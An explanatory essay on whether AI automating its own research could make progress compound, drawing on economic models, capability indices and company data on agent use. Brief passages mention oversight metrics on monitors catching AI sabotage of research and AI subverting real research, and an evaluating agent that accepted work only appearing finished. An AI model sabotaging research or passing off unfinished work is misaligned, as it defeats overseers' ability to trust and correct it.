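These examples are persuasive about the best discoveries, but people remember them because they spread. In METR's speedrun test, the agents mostly found adjustments that were of little use to other models. The question is how often automated research would produce something like the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues allow that it might, for instance by finding a way for models to learn from very little data while people are using them.

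Automation can be narrow within the training process as well, which leads to the growth spurts described earlier. If two steps are both necessary and their costs add up, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. A 1 per cent gain in the second step's efficiency raises overall efficiency by that step's share of the total cost. In the earlier example, each step starts with half the cost and AI improves only the second. After its cost has halved once, its share is 33 per cent. After two halvings it is 20 per cent, and after three it is 11 per cent.

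This can quickly stop a loop from accelerating. Suppose the other responses in the loop multiply to 2.5. The product for the automated step is at first 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so improvement in that step accelerates. After one halving, the product is 2.5 × 0.33, or about 0.83, and the acceleration ends. It could resume if AI became good at the other step, which by then would account for most of the cost.

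### Revenue that buys more compute

All these limits loosen if revenue from better AI pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors. Progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

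Several weak loops can cross this threshold together. Two sectors whose own loops are each below 1 will accelerate if the product of the links between them is greater than the product of the amounts by which their loops fall short of 1. Suppose software research has a loop of strength 0.6 and chip research one of 0.5. The shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.20. If each sector also boosts the other with a strength of 0.5, the links multiply to 0.25, and progress accelerates in both. If the links are only 0.4 each, they multiply to 0.16, and progress fades.

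In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They found that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The six years start when software research is fully automated, so the simulation doesn't predict when, or whether, that will happen.

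Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Acceleration is more likely still when all three operate together. The loops with the best odds also depend on new designs and factories that must come first, which is reassuring in one respect because it delays their effect.

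For a single company, the economic loop is already running. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though outside investors still fund much of their spending. The loop therefore depends partly on investors' expectations, so it could speed up or stop before revenue does. It could accelerate progress even without better algorithms, if each gain in capability brought in enough money to buy the training compute and data for a larger one.

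The loop through the whole economy looks much weaker so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Without faster economic growth, the size of the economy will eventually limit investment. If AI spending started at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year while output stayed flat, it would reach 81 per cent after four years. Local opposition has also been an obstacle and contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

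### Erdil's case for a slower path

Most of these limits came up in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and first author of the chess engine study, spoke with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil estimated a chance of around 20 per cent that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo estimated more than 50 per cent.

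Erdil attributed most of the difference to the idea of a software-only singularity, in which compute is fixed and the supply of data not generated by AI is roughly fixed. Better AI systems would have to improve the efficiency with which they use these resources by many orders of magnitude before the loop stops, delivering perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to be confident that this will happen and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years.

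Kokotajlo replied that companies are close to automating the whole research process, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and he expects limitations such as current models' need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" as it does. Patel takes a similar view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) and predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

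Kokotajlo's reply works only if acceleration can begin before the data problem is solved. That is possible, since AI systems could start with work that computers can check, such as making training more efficient, and use the faster progress to look for methods that learn from less data. If those methods turn out to need large experiments or long experience outside the laboratory, the loop could slow before the systems find them.

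Erdil's slower forecast is still fast by most standards. His median date for full automation is 2040, but by the end of 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His low odds apply to a loop with fixed resources, so they don't cover how much companies could speed up progress by continuing to buy chips.

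## Which measurements could reveal compounding returns

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the strength of a feedback loop that AI companies could measure far better than they have so far. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimating this strength, and tracking when it might pass 1, is "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether acceleration will sustain itself. They calculate it by multiplying the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Most of the figures that companies publish help estimate only one of these factors, or none.

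### Five indicators, from weakest to strongest

| Indicator | Connection to the condition | How it could rise without faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, such as code written or tokens used | Shows that staff use AI, but measures none of the three terms | Longer code, or agents that repeat work |
| Success on research tasks | Shows capability, but not its effect on research | Training on similar tasks, or larger inference budgets |
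| Researcher uplift | Part of the response of research effort to capability, if measured for several models | Optimistic self-reports, or tasks chosen because AI does them well |
| Algorithmic efficiency gained at fixed compute | Shows what research achieved, but not whether AI or people achieved it | Training on a larger model's output without counting the larger model's compute |
| Change in the growth rate across model generations, after allowing for staff and compute | The condition itself | Undercounting new staff and chips, or choosing a slow period as the baseline |

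Activity is the easiest thing to measure, but it is weak evidence of compounding returns. Suppose engineers merge five times as much code now that agents write most of it. If four-fifths of that code is charts, tests and small tools that nobody would have written by hand, it may be useful to them without making the models improve any faster. Token counts are even weaker evidence, because a company can double them by having every agent do its work twice.

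Success rates on research tasks measure ability. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. Most of the benchmarks test agents working alone, and they cover software engineering rather than the choice of research ideas.

Uplift comes closer, but a single figure is not enough. Suppose two companies each find that their newest assistant makes researchers four times as productive. At the first company, uplift rose from 2.25 to 3 to 4 over the last three assistants, each two ECI points better than the one before. That is about 15 per cent a point, roughly the threshold Cunningham and colleagues calculated, if all of the uplift carries over to research effort. At the second company, uplift rose from 3.6 to 3.8 to 4 over the same three steps, or less than 3 per cent a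 point. A survey covering only the newest assistant would not show this difference.

Surveys have other problems too. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Chan and colleagues add that people may overrate a new tool and then underrate it once they are used to it. If AI takes over debugging completely, researchers may stop thinking of debugging as part of their job and leave the gain out of their answers.

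To measure gains in efficiency, a company can train models with last year's methods and with this year's, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. The result is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from AI, new staff or better data. It also doesn't measure the best performance anyone can reach. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which a score of 50 per cent takes less compute to reach every year while the best score stays at 75 per cent.

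The strongest indicator is a change in the growth rate of efficiency. In the Jones model, that growth rate rises or falls at the rate

λ × (growth of research effort) − β × (growth of efficiency).

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and efficiency doubles every year, so research effort must also double every year to keep up the pace. If new staff and chips supply 0.7 of a doubling and better AI supplies another 0.5, effort grows by 1.2 doublings, and the pace of progress at first rises by about 15 per cent a year. This acceleration depends on AI, since staff and chips alone would not maintain the pace. But the loop has a strength of only 0.5, so if the company stopped adding staff and chips, the pace would start to fall by about 29 per cent a year.

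### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Few companies publish their algorithmic efficiency, so outsiders usually look for acceleration in capability scores. They need a scale that covers many years, because models outgrow individual benchmarks quickly. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and assumes that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

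C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, models one, two and three units better score 73, 88 and 95 per cent. These gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points count as equal steps in capability because each multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

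A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if overlapping scores from other models connect their benchmarks.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so calling GPT-5 "15 per cent more capable" is meaningless. A change in slope is still meaningful, because stretching or shifting the scale does not change the ratio of two slopes. The condition for acceleration does not depend on the scale either. If each point were half as big, tripling efficiency would add 14 points instead of 7, and each point would need to raise research effort by about 7 per cent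 instead of 15 for acceleration.

A nonlinear change of scale can change whether progress appears to accelerate. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. If models gain 5 points every four months, the ECI rises in a straight line, while the time horizon accelerates from one hour to two, four and eight.

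ECI is the better of the two measures for detecting compounding. It has risen roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so steady exponential growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) gives a straight line, and compounding would bend that line upwards. The other measure, plotted in hours, appears to accelerate even when it is growing at a steady exponential rate.

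The index still reduces many abilities to one number. Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that uses images. If companies trained harder on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, ECI scores could rise faster with little change in research ability. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, Anthropic's internal version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, and outsiders can't check whether the mix of benchmarks favours recent models.

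*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tested how well its method detects acceleration. On simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38 per cent of simulations in which the pace never changed. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four measures, including ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one index will be mistaken for acceleration.

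### What rival explanations predict

Even a real acceleration can have several causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling of ECI growth to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That change in training could explain the acceleration even if AI systems did none of the research.

| Question | More inference compute | New training method | Faster growth of compute or staff | Research feedback loop |
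|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gain survive at equal inference cost? | Mostly not | Partly, as the method may teach models to reason at greater length | Yes | Yes |
| Does it survive at equal training compute? | Yes | Yes | Not if it came from larger training runs | Yes |
| Is it a single step? | One step for each increase in the budget | A step, or a burst that fades as the method matures | The pace rises to a new level and stays there while inputs keep growing faster | No, the pace keeps rising |
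| Does it grow with each generation of AI assistant? | No | No | No | Yes |
| What happens if staff and chips stop growing? | Gains end when the budget stops rising | Gains continue until the method is used up | The pace falls | The pace still rises |

The easiest comparison is between models at equal inference cost. Suppose a new model solves 70 per cent of a set of tasks with 5 million tokens per task, and its predecessor solved 50 per cent with 1 million. If the older model reaches 65 per cent when it also gets 5 million, three-quarters of the apparent gain came from the larger token budget. The comparison should use dollars as well as tokens, since a larger model costs more per token. Research can also make inference cheaper, which a comparison by tokens alone would miss.

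The explanations can overlap. AI systems might discover the new training method, so a gain that looks like a single step would have come from the feedback loop. Revenue from better models might pay for the extra chips. With a loop strength below 1, each new assistant would help more than the last, but progress would still slow once staff and chips stopped growing. Researchers can distinguish these cases with an experiment that changes one input at a time, but not from a trend line.

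### Experiments that separate them

Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how extra AI capability affects researchers' work. A company could randomly assign similar projects to teams with an older or a newer assistant, give both groups the same chips and inference budget, and compare how much each improves training efficiency. This would reverse Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Intel's engineers by giving some of the staff the older tool.

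The company would need fewer projects if it compared assistants further apart on the ECI. Suppose the time needed for similar projects typically varies by a factor of two. The company would then need almost 400 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent difference between assistants one point apart. At the same threshold of 15 per cent per point, assistants four points apart would differ by about 75 per cent, and around 25 projects in each group would be enough. A third assistant would show whether the gain per point is rising.

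Companies won't like withholding their best model from half of their researchers. They could instead release each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early, which would disrupt their work much less. The two groups would have to keep their discoveries to themselves until everyone has the new model, or the teams with the older model would benefit from the newer one. A few weeks may also be too short to show an effect on research that takes months.

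Such a trial measures how research effort responds to better AI today. To learn whether a chip shortage will weaken that response later, a company would have to vary labour and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomised amounts of each, but acknowledge that this is expensive. Using AI agents for the extra labour would be cheaper.

The easiest of the proposed measurements is a survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The last answer shows how much effort is wasted as a team grows. If doubling both yields only 1.6 times the progress, duplication or delay accounts for the shortfall.

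The other two answers are less useful than they look. If labour and compute carry equal weight, doubling the researchers with compute fixed would multiply research effort by 1.46 at an elasticity of substitution of 2 (good substitutes), 1.41 at 1, and 1.33 at 0.5 (complements). Hardly any manager can estimate progress that precisely. The differences would be larger if the team grew tenfold, but few managers have seen that happen without more chips, so their answers would be closer to guesses.

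### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that companies could track without such experiments. Five mainly concern oversight: whether monitoring systems catch an AI told to sabotage research, how models behave in tests for misalignment, how many defects AI-written work contains, how often AI systems subvert real research, and which actions they may take without approval. The other nine relate more directly to automation and the pace of research.

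| Metric | Possible sign of automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Scores rise | Leaked test questions or a different scaffold |
| People, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | AI alone does best | Less skilled human participants |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Falls faster each year | Better data or larger training runs |
| Staff reports of AI use and uplift | Reported gains rise | Enthusiasm for a new tool |
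| AI's part in major research decisions | AI shapes more of them | A change in what staff are willing to admit |
| Researchers' use of time | Less coding, more directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Fewer people, or a wider spread | Funding or the job market |
| Division of compute between uses | More goes to running AI for research | Wasteful use of agents |
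| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | Larger experiments or dearer chips |

Most of these metrics measure the extent of automation, which doesn't necessarily track the strength of the loop. The number of researchers could grow as AI improves, because people become more valuable while some essential tasks still depend on them. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if researchers spent less time coding, more compute went to running AI, and efficiency also improved faster, the three changes together would be much more persuasive than any one alone.

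The metrics also have no set limits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already report several similar figures, but that neither has proposed values that would trigger restrictions.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that could be used directly in their condition. The largest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also want training compute for models released since 2024, efficiency measured at several scales, staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and measurements of how much progress AI systems, people and mixed teams make per dollar on real training problems.

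A company that considers its budget breakdown too sensitive to publish could instead publish its total research spending and an index of the prices it pays. If spending triples in a year while prices fall by a quarter, research effort has risen fourfold. If efficiency also triples, the shortcut gives an r of about 0.8, whereas without the price index it would give 1.

### A doubled pace as a policy threshold

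Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for AI-accelerated research at a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly attributable to AI. This is a sensible trigger for safety measures because faster progress, whatever its cause, leaves less time to prepare. The threshold also covers the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a danger METR found missing from the February risk report.

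As a test for compounding, the threshold can produce both false positives and false negatives. A one-off speed-up that halves a company's doubling time would meet it without any compounding. A company with an r of 1.25, fully automated research and a first doubling time of six months would be accelerating from the start, but would take 23 months to double its pace and meet the threshold.

The result also depends on which kind of progress doubles. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubles, efficiency grows 9-fold a year and effective compute 36-fold, but the ECI rises only 44 per cent faster. To double the slope of the ECI, effective compute would have to grow 144-fold a year. If training compute still grew 4-fold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold.

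"Plausibly attributable" is also a weaker standard than the condition requires. In the earlier example, where AI supplied 0.5 of a doubling in research effort, one could plausibly attribute the acceleration to AI, but it would have ended without more staff and chips. To show compounding, Anthropic would have to estimate what its pace would have been with staff and chips held constant, and show that it would still have risen.

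### Perplexity as a shared measure

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. He argued that companies should compare how well their models predict text the models have not seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one-half, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

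OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred this to tracking compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

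Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss curve in reply. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected to basing a limit on loss, because loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and because such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. As an example of what loss misses, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

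Comparing companies by their models' loss is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but a company could still lower its score by training on more text that resembles the test.

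To detect compounding from a loss curve, researchers also need to know the training compute behind each point, because larger training runs lower the loss even if algorithms stay the same. The curve's slope is harder to interpret than ECI's because loss approaches a floor set by how unpredictable text is. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fifth of the loss above that floor. The loss above the floor then falls from 0.50 to 0.40, 0.32 and 0.26, so steady growth in effective compute produces smaller and smaller drops. If loss fell in a straight line instead, that would indicate that growth in effective compute was accelerating.

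A flat pretraining loss would not rule out compounding returns. AI systems could keep finding better reinforcement learning methods, and the models improved by those methods could find still better ones, without any change in pretraining loss.

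## How much of AI research AI now does

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Most of the figures count activity or success on individual tasks, but they show which parts of the work have changed.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. These figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

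Most of the growth came in one burst. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, read OpenAI's chart as showing about $150 a day in June and much of July, then a steep climb to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, one better model roughly quadrupled the amount of AI that researchers chose to use, though that doesn't show how much more research they did.

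OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. The October figures below come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the figure for the heaviest users comes from Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

| Measure | September report (mid-August) | November report (October) |
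|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Heavy users' daily use | Over $7,000 (90th percentile) | Up to $23,000 |
| Eight-hour agent workdays for each workday of a researcher | 3.1 | 5.7 |

Spending rose about fourfold between the two reports, while running time less than doubled. Each hour of agent time therefore seems to have become more expensive, although comparing a median with an average is risky. Agents may spend many of those hours waiting for programs to finish.

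At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $600,000 worth of AI in 250 working days. OpenAI probably spends less than this, because it doesn't pay its own list prices. But the figure still suggests that running AI is becoming a large part of the research budget.

### From writing code to watching experiments

OpenAI also classified its agents' work using a list of research activities from Epoch AI. The list divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. In January, agents mostly wrote code. By August, they were doing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a very small share of their output.

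Some of the best evidence that agents are useful comes from a change in how OpenAI's staff seek technical help. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours to help with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This evidence doesn't depend on a model's judgement or on how productive people feel, but it concerns only one kind of work and doesn't show how much sooner the experiments finished.

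In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system could meet it while failing at most of the longer tasks it attempts. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

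### Success on delegated tasks

The November report estimates how often agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If success kept falling with task length at the October rate, agents would finish about one in six of the tasks that take a person three working days. People can improve on this by steering the agents, which the definition of an intern allows. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. "Intern" is therefore a fair description of a system that needs supervision, but it doesn't imply that OpenAI can leave the system to complete several days of research on its own.

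Results also vary by type of task. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference.

To judge success for the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of researchers' sessions. The reported success rate leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks in 100 succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the reported rate would be 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. A classifier may also accept work that only looks finished, as the evaluating agent did in Trehan and Chopra's failed experiments.

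A change in what people delegate could bias the trend even if the classifier made no mistakes. Suppose researchers delegate only training-run checks, which succeed 79 per cent of the time, and inference coding, which succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If checks rise from 10 to 40 per cent of tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 per cent, even though the agents have not improved at either task. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, since monitoring was one of the categories that grew most between January and August.

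The rise could also understate the improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks. The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both have contributed to the rise. OpenAI could separate these two effects by giving its March and October models the same sample of tasks.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the fix, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

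The estimate weights each task by the time a person would need, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, people would need 74 per cent of the time for the same work, so they could do about 1.35 times as much. Supervision would reduce this gain, while Claude's help with the other 74 per cent would add to it. The sharp rise since February is therefore compatible with a modest gain in overall output.

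### Eight times the code

The most quoted figure of this kind comes from Anthropic's June essay, which reported that the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That was up from 2.5 times in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Writing eight times as much code raises research output less than eightfold, because research also includes work such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding and half on everything else before AI. If AI speeds up only the coding, and the two kinds of work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, researchers still divide their time evenly. They produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, so their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

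The result barely changes with the elasticity, as long as researchers divide their time so as to get the most done.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Rise in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend the time they save on that work, so code output rises eightfold only if coding becomes extremely fast. A smaller speed-up is enough if code can replace much of the other work, because researchers then spend most of their time coding. At an elasticity of zero, each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, so code output could at most double even if coding took no time, and an eightfold rise would mean that most of the extra code was unnecessary.

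Even 2.8 is too high if AI writes longer code. In a 2025 trial by METR, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI. Suppose code is now 1.5 times as long for the same functionality, and half of that functionality contributes almost nothing to research. The eightfold rise in code is then a 2.7-fold rise in useful code, which raises a researcher's output 1.6-fold.

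Research also needs chips. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in the earlier estimates, the 1.6-fold gain would raise research effort by about 18 per cent and the full 2.8-fold gain by 41 per cent. So under ordinary assumptions, an eightfold increase in code can mean less than a 50 per cent increase in research effort. These figures leave out any help AI gives with tasks other than coding, which would raise them.

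OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that the November charts show a steep rise in token use and roughly eight times as many lines of code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. In September, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since January 2025, but also that its compute had grown a great deal. A shortage of chips could explain why more code no longer leads to more experiments. Researchers might also be running fewer but better experiments, which a simple count would not show.

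Checking results takes time too. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. An AI laboratory whose agents produce many more candidate improvements would have to spend more time finding the faulty ones.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Researchers' own impressions take into account the time they spend on checking and failed attempts, which counts of code leave out. But these impressions can be badly wrong. In the 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

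That result is out of date because the developers used early-2025 models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a follow-up described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models did speed developers up, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld some tasks, because they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to risk working without it.

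METR's study measures too small a gain if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI makes four of them three times as fast and the other six 1.2 times as fast, so all ten take 6.3 hours, a 1.6-fold speed-up. If the developer keeps the first four out of the study, METR measures only a 1.2-fold speed-up.

Developers also run several agents at once now, so a trial that times each task can record a slowdown even when the developer gets more done. If three agents work in parallel and each takes four hours on a task that would take a person three, each task takes an hour longer, but the developer finishes all three in four hours instead of nine.

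Survey results also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers in May how much more value they were creating with AI. They reported 1.4 to 2 times as much, far below the 4-fold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported. The different question may explain part of the gap, but Anthropic's engineers also use stronger models and do different work.

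In its November survey, OpenAI asked 101 people about a trade-off instead. The median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive, which is close to the METR survey's figure. This assumes that the people given up are as productive as those who stay. The question is more concrete but still hypothetical, so enthusiasm for the agents could have inflated the answers.

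### Longer tasks and weak judgement

METR's time horizon measures what agents can do by themselves, usually at a 50 per cent success rate. By early 2026, the best models could do almost every task in METR's set, most of which had taken human contractors eight hours or less.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It puts the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months, or ten-fold growth a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. The difference is only weak evidence that the pace had risen, because the uncertainty range for the January estimate extended down to 107 days, slightly less than 3.6 months, and the two estimates use different tasks.

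METR's doubling times appear more reliable than its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times are too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages the times of only successful human attempts, and counting the failed ones raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

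The difficulty of tasks for AI also doesn't always rise evenly with the time they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

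The November update also tested judgement, with much worse results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied the limits of benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

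This failure matters because designing evaluations is part of AI research. An automated laboratory would need new tests as its models became too capable for the old ones. Reinforcement learning offers little help in designing them, because no program can determine whether researchers would learn anything useful from a new evaluation.

Staff interviewed by OpenAI gave a more mixed picture of research judgement. They complained about careless AI output and criticised the agents' choices. They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

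These findings are compatible because pretraining ideas are easier to judge than evaluations. Researchers can test a pretraining idea by checking whether it helps a model learn more from the same compute. An agent can therefore contribute good pretraining ideas even if most of its suggestions are bad, as long as people or small experiments filter out the bad ones. There is no comparable test of whether an evaluation is useful. AI may therefore become a major source of ideas in some parts of research while people still make most of the decisions in others.

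### Minutes or hours

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how well AI does real research. He compares them with success rates OpenAI and Google have published for internal work. Google's figures come from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam uses horizons at 80 per cent success instead of 50, and predicts each model's horizon from its ECI score.

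At that success rate, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasts in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times too long for both companies. Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

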